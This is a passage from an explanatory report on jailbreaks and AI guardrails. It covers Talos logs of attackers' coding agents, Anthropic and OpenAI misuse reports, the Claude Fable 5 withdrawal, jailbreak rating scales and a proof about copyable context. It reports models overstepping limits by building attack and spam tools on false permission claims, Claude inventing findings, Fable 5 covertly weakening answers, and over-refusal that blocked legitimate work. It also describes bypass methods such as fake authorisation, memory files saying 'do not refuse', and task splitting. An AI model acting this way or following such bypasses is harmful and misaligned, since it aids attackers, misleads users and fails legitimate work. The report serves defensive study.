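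To test whether length alone reduced detection, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from diluting the harmful passage with harmless text. In six of the filters, the share of attention on the harmful passage shrank by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew.

These filters did much worse than the chat models in Fu and colleagues' tests. Those models nearly always handled a complete harmful request safely, even inside a very long text. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but small filters may be a weak point in long conversations even when the model they protect is not.

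Checking a long input in pieces improved the six filters' average performance by 22% across five benchmarks. But unlike an exchange classifier, a filter that checks only one piece at a time can't connect a nickname with the message that introduced it. It would also do badly on Fu and colleagues' scattered fragments. A provider may therefore need to check both the pieces and the whole input.

It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes and classifiers on past jailbreaks, they cut off conversations at 20,000 tokens, well short of the longest inputs in this test.

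### What a break costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has attacked more commercial systems than most academic teams can. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. It also reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this means the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

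The rise is large, but it comes from comparing two models and applies only to certain kinds of malicious request. AISI warns that safeguards vary a lot between models. Anthropic's bounties also covered only weapons that could cause mass casualties. Someone who wants a plan for discouraging voters, like the one Transformer's journalist obtained, may have to get past little more than the model's trained refusal.

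Several hours of expert work would stop most people who try a few jailbreaks they found online. It wouldn't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. And only the person who finds a universal jailbreak has to pay the full price. If it takes C hours to find and works N times before the provider fixes it, the average cost is

C / N

hours per use. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find and then worked 100 times would cost about four minutes per use. Providers can therefore raise an attacker's costs by making jailbreaks harder to find or by detecting and fixing them sooner. A bounty measures only the first.

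Automation could also reduce the human time needed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its list of posts up to late October shows no newer estimate of the expert time required, so the 40-fold figure may already be out of date. But automated searches usually need many attempts, which a provider that monitors accounts may notice.

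The evidence that every system can be broken is stronger than the evidence that attacks now take more effort, because it comes from several independent teams and one success is enough to show that a system can be broken. The evidence on effort comes mainly from AISI's work on two models and Anthropic's tests of its own product, though the two agree. Some attacks also make the model's answers less accurate, which further hinders the attacker. The best safeguards of 2025 were probably much better than those of a year earlier at keeping unskilled users from getting help with weapons of mass destruction. There is no comparable evidence that they would have stopped a skilled team with time and money.

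## What logs from real attackers show

Many real attackers seem to have needed only a sentence to get past AI guardrails, while the testers who attacked complete safeguard systems often spent hours looking for a way past them. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of logs that hackers' AI tools had left behind. Talos found that most of the time, users said they were allowed to do something and the model complied.

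### Claims of permission

Coding agents store the conversation record on the user's computer, so a careless user can leak it. Talos collected logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor, an AI code editor. Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the attackers had exposed these files online by mistake.

Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery in the logs. It lists five simpler methods, all of which resemble things that honest users do.

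| What attackers did | Why an honest user might do the same |
|---|---|
| Claimed to own the target | Companies test their own systems |
| Called the work a hacking contest or a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) | Many security researchers take part in both |
| Split the work across sessions and files | Programmers often work this way |
| Stored permission in a memory file in advance | It saves repeating the terms of a job |
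| Used neutral wording | Most technical instructions are neutral |

Talos doesn't mention anyone deleting refusals or inventing assistant messages, although these attackers held their own conversation records. They may not have needed to edit them. Deletions would also be hard to spot, because a log with its refusal removed looks like one in which the model never refused. Axios reports that some attackers opened new sessions partway through a task to get around restrictions.

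Describing an attack as a contest worked even when the targets were real. A Chinese-speaking operator did this repeatedly while an AI agent carried out more than 4,200 actions, many against live surveillance-camera services. The agent found recordings, some nearly a day long, that anyone could play without an account.

Claims of permission didn't always work. In several conversations, the model asked for a link to the bug bounty or a written agreement before it would test a company's systems. It refused to run an attack program against a live website for a Brazilian operator without written authorisation, and it declined to make a fake staff login form. But in other conversations, the same operator briefly claimed to own a site or server, and the model went on to attack passwords. It tried about 1.9 million passwords in one test, and none worked.

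### A refusal after the tool was built

One user with little understanding of programming wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. The user said it was to test protection they had developed for their home network. The model wrote the tool after the user answered its questions about the target.

The user then complained that the bots, or remotely controlled machines, weren't connecting properly, and mentioned Android televisions. The model began to object, probably because so many machines were connecting. The user replied that the devices were their own virtual machines, simulated computers meant to make the traffic look realistic. This time the model didn't accept the claim and kept objecting as the user tried repeatedly. But it had already delivered the basic tool, and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions.

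After the late refusal, the user still had the code but lost the model's help with it. They couldn't fix or improve the tool alone, and Talos mentions attacks for money only as something they might do next. A skilled programmer could have finished the tool from the basic version, so late refusals hinder unskilled attackers most, as long as those attackers don't take the code to another model.

Refusing at the start would have stopped this user, but it would also have stopped people who really were testing their own defences. The model could instead have written a tool that sent traffic only to the user's own network, the kind of safer task that Uppaal and colleagues recommend. An attacker might have removed the restriction, but this one would probably have struggled to do so without help.

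### An objection that gave way to one claim

Another user had a model build and run a bulk-mail system to find out which of tens of millions of email addresses still worked. The system sent each address a harmless-looking privacy notice from a site called Tubely and recorded whether it arrived and whether anyone opened it. Addresses that worked became more valuable for later campaigns.

When the user asked whether this was legal, the model gave a sound answer. It said that a company may clean up a list of its own subscribers, but that some of these addresses belonged to customers of another company, BigBasket, who had never signed up to Tubely. A message about their "account" would mislead them, and the model called the scheme "phishing-adjacent". When the user challenged the legal argument, the model conceded some of the challenge but kept its main objection, noting that American law still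 bans deceptive email headers.

The user then claimed that the addresses came from Tubely's own former users, about 50 million of them. The model stopped objecting and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also made up an explanation for the file names, suggesting that "bigbasket" was only a label Tubely's staff had given to a batch of data. The user had elsewhere described the files as separate audiences from other sources.

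The model was right to treat the origin of the addresses as important, since a company has a better case for writing to its own users than to strangers. But it mistakenly accepted a claim that contradicted the user's earlier descriptions. Better reasoning could have caught that contradiction, but not a lie kept consistent from the start. Talos found further evidence outside the conversation, in complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely had collected members' address books and sent invitations to their contacts. It also linked the old site and the new scheme to the same operator.

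A firm objection from the model could have held the project back considerably, because the model was its main programmer and the user often gave instructions as short as "u do it". The model's poor engineering turned out to be the bigger obstacle. The emails failed a standard authentication check throughout the logged period, and Gmail eventually limited how many it would accept, regardless of the user's story about where the addresses came from.

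### Permission stored in advance

Many AI tools keep notes in memory files that the model reads in every session. A fraudster, probably Russian-speaking, wrote in one that the user was a penetration tester, someone organisations pay to break into their systems, and that every target had been approved. The fraudster also added instructions not to refuse or question the user. The main project was a chatbot for cheating people, mostly out of cryptocurrency.

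A memory file carries over to new sessions, so after a refusal the fraudster could start again with the claim already in place instead of having to argue for it each time. The stored claim is still no better evidence than a typed one.

Classifiers can read memory files too, as Anthropic's do on Claude Opus 5, but an attacker's file may look much like an honest one. Talos found a workspace that seemed to belong to a legitimate researcher taking part in a real bug bounty. Its instruction file listed the permitted and forbidden targets and the payment for each class of flaw. The model helped produce more than 40 findings without objection. An attacker could write a similar file about a bounty that doesn't exist.

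Another kind of stored permission lets an agent run certain commands without asking its user first. A French-speaking operator had approved 121 types of command in advance, including some that checked whether stolen login details worked. The operation had a list of 9,180 internet hosts and collected data from 54 targets. Talos recovered no conversations from this operator, so it is unclear whether the model ever objected. Requiring approval for each command protects users from an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect victims when the user wants the commands to run.

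### Split tasks and a false employer

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a much larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built software that divided break-ins into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping to test defences.

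The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported obtaining login details that didn't work.

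Trained refusal didn't stop the campaign. Anthropic noticed it because the activity was so sustained, peaking at several operations a second, and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. Monitoring across requests could detect a pattern that no single request revealed, but only after some break-ins had succeeded.

Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning helped models detect a harmful aim scattered through one long text. It would help much less here, because no single instance of the model had to receive all the pieces. Talos describes an automated hacking toolkit that also divides the work, using more than a dozen specialised agents, 15 sets of instructions and mostly neutral wording. Its operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

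### What the models refused

Talos saw only what attackers had left on their machines, but AI companies can see activity on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and several of its cases include both a refusal and what the user did next.

| User | What Claude refused | What happened next |
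|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | The user split the work into smaller sessions, and the safeguards became less consistent |
| User linked to Chinese security services | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | The user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to control |
| Seller of an election-manipulation service in Malaysia | Several requests, including one involving a false dossier | The user negotiated milder wording and continued towards the same goal |
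| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants to provoke action against them | The user switched to claims from anonymous sources |
| Iranian surveillance units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Claude still wrote much of the surveillance software |

These cases fit the laboratory results on rewording, in which models refused plain requests much more reliably than disguised ones. Some refusals were still useful. The Russian propagandist had to change the most dangerous request, and Claude also declined to help a China-based operation with covert interrogation. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical, so we can't tell from the table how often a refusal ends an attempt.

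Similarly, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company's models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that most of the misuse it saw involved requests that looked innocent. For example, OpenAI says that when a model refused to write malicious code for Russian-speaking criminals, they asked for the components instead. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

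Bans, like refusals, can come too late. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all requests from a weapons group in Yemen. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that could run without Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Banning the consultant stopped further work with Claude, but the platform runs on local computers with a local model.

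### Moving to another model

An attacker who meets a refusal can also take the request to another model. A Spanish-speaking operator asked a model to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram, a messaging service, and the model objected. The operator spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The operator's agent then copied one app's database, which held details of over 1,300 users, and prepared a cryptocurrency withdrawal.

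Some services automatically switch to another model for requests that the first would refuse. Anthropic found a reseller that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One grant application proposed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, and Anthropic's classifier blocked all the exchanges about it. The reseller's developers had built a way to reroute requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. When they later extended the rerouting, Claude wrote much of the code because they had described it as a remedy for over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the reseller regained access within days.

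Rerouting can leave the user with worse help. Another researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, and the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have.

A refusal's value therefore depends partly on how good the next available model is. An uncensored model was good enough for the Telegram attacks, but the alternatives used for the bird flu research were much weaker, although this is Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards. Attackers also needn't abandon a guarded model completely. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation.

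### People missing from the logs

Talos could study only attackers who had exposed their files. More careful attackers are missing from the sample, and they may be better at getting around guardrails. People who gave up after the first refusal are probably missing too, because they would have left little behind.

Recovered logs could make guardrails look much weaker than they are if the logs come mainly from attackers who succeeded. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a crime, 900 give up when the model refuses, and the other 100 claim to have permission and succeed. If only those 100 leave a project for researchers to find, every recovered log will contain a successful bypass, although the guardrail stopped 90% of the people who tried. Talos doesn't count refused and answered requests, and it chose its cases to show the range of activity, so we can't calculate an attack success rate from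 its findings.

Company data has a similar gap. Anthropic's *Attack navigator* analyses 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so it leaves out anyone the company didn't catch. A provider could count the users who stop after a refusal, but some of them would be honest people whose requests the model wrongly refused.

As with its comparison of commercial models, Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings, since Talos responds to security breaches for paying customers. Biasini told Axios that companies should build their own guardrails rather than trust those of the models. He also acknowledged that models are in a difficult position because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

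Talos has also criticised guardrails for being too strict. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how a commercial model refused to analyse evidence from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company, which delayed the response. Both complaints can be true because an attacker can leave out or explain away whatever looks harmful, while someone investigating a break-in has to show the model the real attack.

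## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a reported bypass

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, three days after releasing it. The US government had learned of a way around the model's guardrails and treated it as a matter of national security, while Anthropic considered it minor. Measuring how often the bypass worked could not settle the dispute, because a bypass can work every time and still give an attacker nothing new. By November, an industry group had published a draft scale for rating how much a bypass matters.

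### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to the public. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that when Fable 5's safeguards caught a request about cybersecurity or biology, they passed it to a weaker model and notified the user.

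The classifiers also blocked many harmless requests, as Anthropic had expected. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but after strong objections from researchers, the company promised within a day to make it visible.

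According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals in the US or abroad from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to keep foreign nationals from advanced AI.

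The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### What the bypass produced

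Press accounts credit researchers at Amazon with finding the bypass, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms this. The description of the bypass as an ordinary request to repair code is incomplete. On 12 June, Anthropic likewise described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. But on 30 June, it added that the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit one.

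The exploit matters because working attack code brings an attacker a step closer to using a flaw, whereas a list of flaws is useful to the software's maintainers. Anthropic didn't publish the wording of the prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much they differed from a programmer's everyday requests.

Apart from Amazon's report, people had also reported other jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic said the ones disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings that gave no help specific to a Mythos-class model. As far as Anthropic knew, only one potential jailbreak had been reported to the government.

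After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known, legitimate users |
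| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow it, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

A request to check and repair code could fall into any of the last three categories, depending on what the model finds and writes. High and low risk are especially hard for a classifier to separate, because the difference depends on what other models can do. That information isn't in the request or the code, and it changes whenever another company releases a model.

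Anthropic calls the precautionary blocks a safety margin. The classifiers stop requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If a user gets an answer that the margin should have blocked, the guardrail has failed, but the answer may still be harmless.

Anthropic says that Amazon's method reached only this margin. That is plausible for the simple flaws but less so for the exploit, because Anthropic also says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It explains the exploit by saying that much weaker models could write the same code. The published categories make an exception for finding flaws that such models could also find, but they don't clearly extend it to exploiting those flaws.

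### Why the two sides disagreed

Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. In its 12 June statement, the company had described the flaws as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little capability away from attackers.

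Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It argued that if everyone had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, essentially all releases of advanced models would stop. The wider evidence supports this, since AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Anthropic had never promised that Fable 5 would resist every jailbreak. It aimed to make narrow ones unhelpful and universal ones expensive, and it kept customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

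The government's reasons are harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the national-security concern and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Most of what is public about the bypass therefore comes from Anthropic, which wanted to make the model available again.

Officials were worried about AI-assisted hacking in general. On 22 June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced models would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance wrote (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*). Around the time of the order against Anthropic, the US cyber defence agency CISA cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, citing AI.

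Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards would give the public that ability.

A demonstration also shows only the minimum a method can do. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models could also find, but the same prompting might have worked on harder code and revealed flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Repeating Amazon's tasks on other models can't rule this out. A better test would apply the method to difficult software and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test like this.

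Many security specialists have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic cites that view in its defence. It also acknowledges the main counterargument, that attackers can build exploits from public reports and security patches.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, examined the safeguards before and after the changes. Anthropic reports that they found both versions "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's account of their opinion.

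In late July, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported independent tests of four models using 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, including cybersecurity. It found no universal attacks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 on Grok 4.5. These results support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was unusually hard to break broadly. They don't settle the argument about Amazon's method, because nobody claimed that method was universal.

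Outside researchers, however, have complained that AI companies judge the severity of their own failures. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies before release, so researchers without such contacts presumably have a harder time. The complaint is about the industry, but it applies to Fable 5 because Anthropic both ran the comparison and announced its result.

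### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an additional classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

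The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and another wording may still work. Retrying the original wording would also help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, unless Anthropic's monitoring stopped the account first.

The fallback model makes the new classifier's benefit less clear. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit demonstration, so a user whose request is redirected to it might get similar help, unless its own safeguards intervene. If Anthropic is right that the method exposed only simple flaws, the classifier denies attackers almost nothing. It offers real protection only if the method could also have exposed flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, as the government may have feared.

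Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often. Because honest requests vastly outnumber attacks, even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 uses the bypass, and the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag about ten honest requests for every attack it caught. These users would still get an answer, but from Opus 4.8 instead of the model they had chosen.

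Anthropic also opened a programme through which researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. If these measures work, officials and Anthropic could examine a finding like Amazon's together before anyone decides whether to withdraw a model.

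### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic said the dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July, it published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the plan to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. It presents the plan as significant less for its novelty than as a sign that AI companies had reached a conclusion already familiar to people who manage such flaws.

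The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, then released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum is inviting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

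Raters give a jailbreak 0 to 3 points on each of four criteria. Capability gain and capability scope measure its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it. The total determines a rating from low to critical. The last two columns below contain illustrative scores, not the Forum's ratings. One is for Amazon's bypass, assuming Anthropic's account is correct. The other is for a hypothetical universal jailbreak that takes skill to use and a lot of money to find.

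| Criterion | 0 points | 3 points | Amazon's bypass | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to existing models and tools | Makes the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort | 2 | 1 |
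| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5 | 7 |

The totals are close, even though the universal jailbreak would be far more dangerous. A narrow rewording often scores well on ease because anyone could type it. The Forum therefore uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum for the rating, so a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools can't earn a high rating by being easy to use. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings.

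Anthropic's July draft has a similar rule. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest of five levels. Otherwise, raters add the four scores to find a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow method uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software.

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available when it is rated. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been severe. Finding it with a jailbroken model today would add nothing, because every scanner detects it.

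### Where the ratings could mislead

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools helps a company decide which problem to fix first, but it can hide a problem shared across the industry. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If raters count those jailbroken models as existing tools, they will rate one company's failures as less serious because another company's safeguards are weak. Each company could then truthfully say its own jailbreak is unimportant because attackers have alternatives.

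An earlier scale, *Jailbreak Evaluation* from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, treats shared weaknesses in the opposite way and rates a method that works on ten models as more serious than one that works on a single model. 0DIN's scale measures how many models a method breaks, while the Forum's measures what an attacker gains from breaking one of them. A government deciding whether to restrict a single product would need the Forum's measure, but a regulator concerned about the whole industry would also want 0DIN's.

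A jailbreak that adds little capability can still matter to unskilled attackers. Anthropic's draft reserves its highest score for capability gain for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. Tom's Hardware gives denial-of-service attacks as an example of a small gain, because attackers can already buy them on the black market. The user in Talos' logs with nearly 2,000 televisions might have bought one too, but had a model write the tool instead.

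The damage a jailbreak can do also depends on which systems the model can access. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. The same bypass is more dangerous in an agent connected to a company's customer records than in a chatbot that can only write text. The Forum's four criteria describe the jailbreak and don't separately score what the model is connected to.

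A common scale also doesn't settle who assigns the scores, which was part of Gleave's complaint. For Fable 5, the most important score would have been capability gain. Anthropic could have justified a score of zero by testing other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. The government could still have demanded a test on harder software before accepting any score.

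## What can be proved, and what verified access adds

Experiments can show that a particular guardrail fails, but not that every possible guardrail would, so several research teams have tried to prove limits. The most relevant proof concerns dual-use requests, where an honest user and an attacker want the same answer. If the attacker can imitate the honest user, no amount of training will let a model reliably tell from the conversation alone which is which. The proof doesn't rule out checks outside the conversation, and OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes that use such checks for security work.

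### The least help an attacker must get

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (Wu et al., 2026) builds its proof on the fact that a model has to decide what to answer before anyone uses the answer. If a security tester and an intruder both ask about the same software flaw, they differ in what they do afterwards, which the model can't see. It sees only copyable evidence, meaning anything a legitimate user says or does in the conversation that an attacker can imitate.

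Suppose a user claims that a company has hired them to test its software, and asks about a flaw in it. Wu and colleagues list four kinds of answer to such a request. The table uses invented values to show how the proof works.

| Answer | Legitimate value | Attacker value |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on reducing the risk | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Analysis of the flaw's root cause | 0.7 | 0.3 |
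| Full working exploit | 1 | 0.95 |

An answer's legitimate value is how much it helps if the user's story is true. Its attacker value is how much the same text helps an intruder who puts it to the most damaging use available. The proof applies when a request meets the dual-use condition, which means that every answer with some legitimate value also has some attacker value, though not necessarily the same amount.

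Commercial models choose from a range like this. In an example OpenAI published, the standard version of GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for a known flaw but offered tools for detecting it and advice on fixing it. The version for verified users wrote a demonstration that included exploit code. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a test of eight models on security requests, also has a category for useful answers that leave out the most dangerous details.

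A guardrail can also vary its answers at random, so its behaviour comes down to a probability μ(a) for each answer a. Write u_B(a) for the legitimate value of an answer and u_M(a) for its attacker value. If a developer wants honest users to get an average value of at least q, the least help that attackers can get is

Γ(q) = min Σ μ(a) u_M(a), subject to Σ μ(a) u_B(a) ≥ q,

where the minimum runs over every possible mix of answers. For q = 0.7, the best mix is to give everyone the root-cause analysis, so Γ(0.7) = 0.3. The developer could also reach 0.7 by handing out full exploits 70% of the time and refusing otherwise, but attackers would then get 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665.

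For q = 0.85, the best mix is half root-cause analyses and half exploits, which gives

Γ(0.85) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.625.

Honest users gain 0.15 over the first target, but attackers get more than twice as much help, because the developer can reach the higher target only by giving out some exploits.

Under the dual-use condition, Γ(q) is above zero for every useful target. If ρ is the lowest ratio of attacker value to legitimate value among the useful answers, then Γ(q) is at least ρq. In the table, the advice on reducing risk has the lowest ratio, 0.25, so meeting a target of 0.7 gives attackers a value of at least 0.175. The true minimum is higher because that advice alone isn't useful enough to reach the target.

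### Why more questions don't lower the floor

A developer might hope to do better by having the model first ask who hired the user, which systems the contract covers and how the client will use the report. The model would then give exploits only to users with convincing answers.

This fails in the worst case. Suppose a guardrail of this kind, asking any number of questions, gives honest users an average value of at least q. An attacker who knows how honest users respond can respond the same way at every step. The guardrail then receives the same conversations with the same frequencies, so it gives the attacker the same mix of answers. That mix has a legitimate value of at least q, so by the definition of Γ(q) it gives attackers at least Γ(q). The developer could have achieved that minimum without asking any questions, by using the best mix for everyone.

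The result holds even if the questions are unpredictable, because the attacker copies a way of answering instead of a fixed script. It also holds for a better classifier, since the proof sets no limit on the guardrail's intelligence or computing power.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a developer can have only two of three things: useful answers, a guarantee that attackers get less help than Γ(q), and access without a trusted credential. Refusing everyone gives up useful answers, and using the best mix gives up the guarantee. A developer who wants both has to require a trusted credential.

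The easiest assumption to challenge is that attackers can answer as honest users would. Someone who has never tested a company's defences may reveal this when a model asks about the terms of the contract. The result then weakens gradually. Let δ be the largest gap between the probabilities of any outcome in honest conversations and in the attacker's closest imitation. The lowest limit on attackers' help that any guardrail can guarantee is between Γ(q) − δ and Γ(q). If δ is 0.05, attackers in the example still get at least 0.25 when honest users get 0.7.

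Wu and colleagues don't measure δ for any product, but they give reasons to think it is often small. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 successfully posed as a security firm, and bots pass CAPTCHAs about as often as people do. An attacker could also ask another AI model to write answers that sound like a professional's.

Splitting a job across sessions doesn't help the developer. If the help from each session adds up, the minimum for the whole series is the sum of the sessions' minimums. This holds even when the guardrail has the record of every earlier session, because an attacker who can copy one honest conversation can, in principle, copy a long series of them.

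### Signed records and the theorem's limits

The theorem limits what locking the conversation record can achieve. A signature over the whole sequence of messages can prove only that the conversation took place as recorded, not that the user was truthful. Instead of inventing a friendly exchange, an attacker can have a real one and make false claims in it, and the provider will sign it.

In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) propose records that reveal tampering and trace where each piece of text came from. They report that their system detected every attack in their tests with no false alarms. Like Microsoft's proposed signatures, the system would stop invented assistant messages but not lies in messages the user really wrote.

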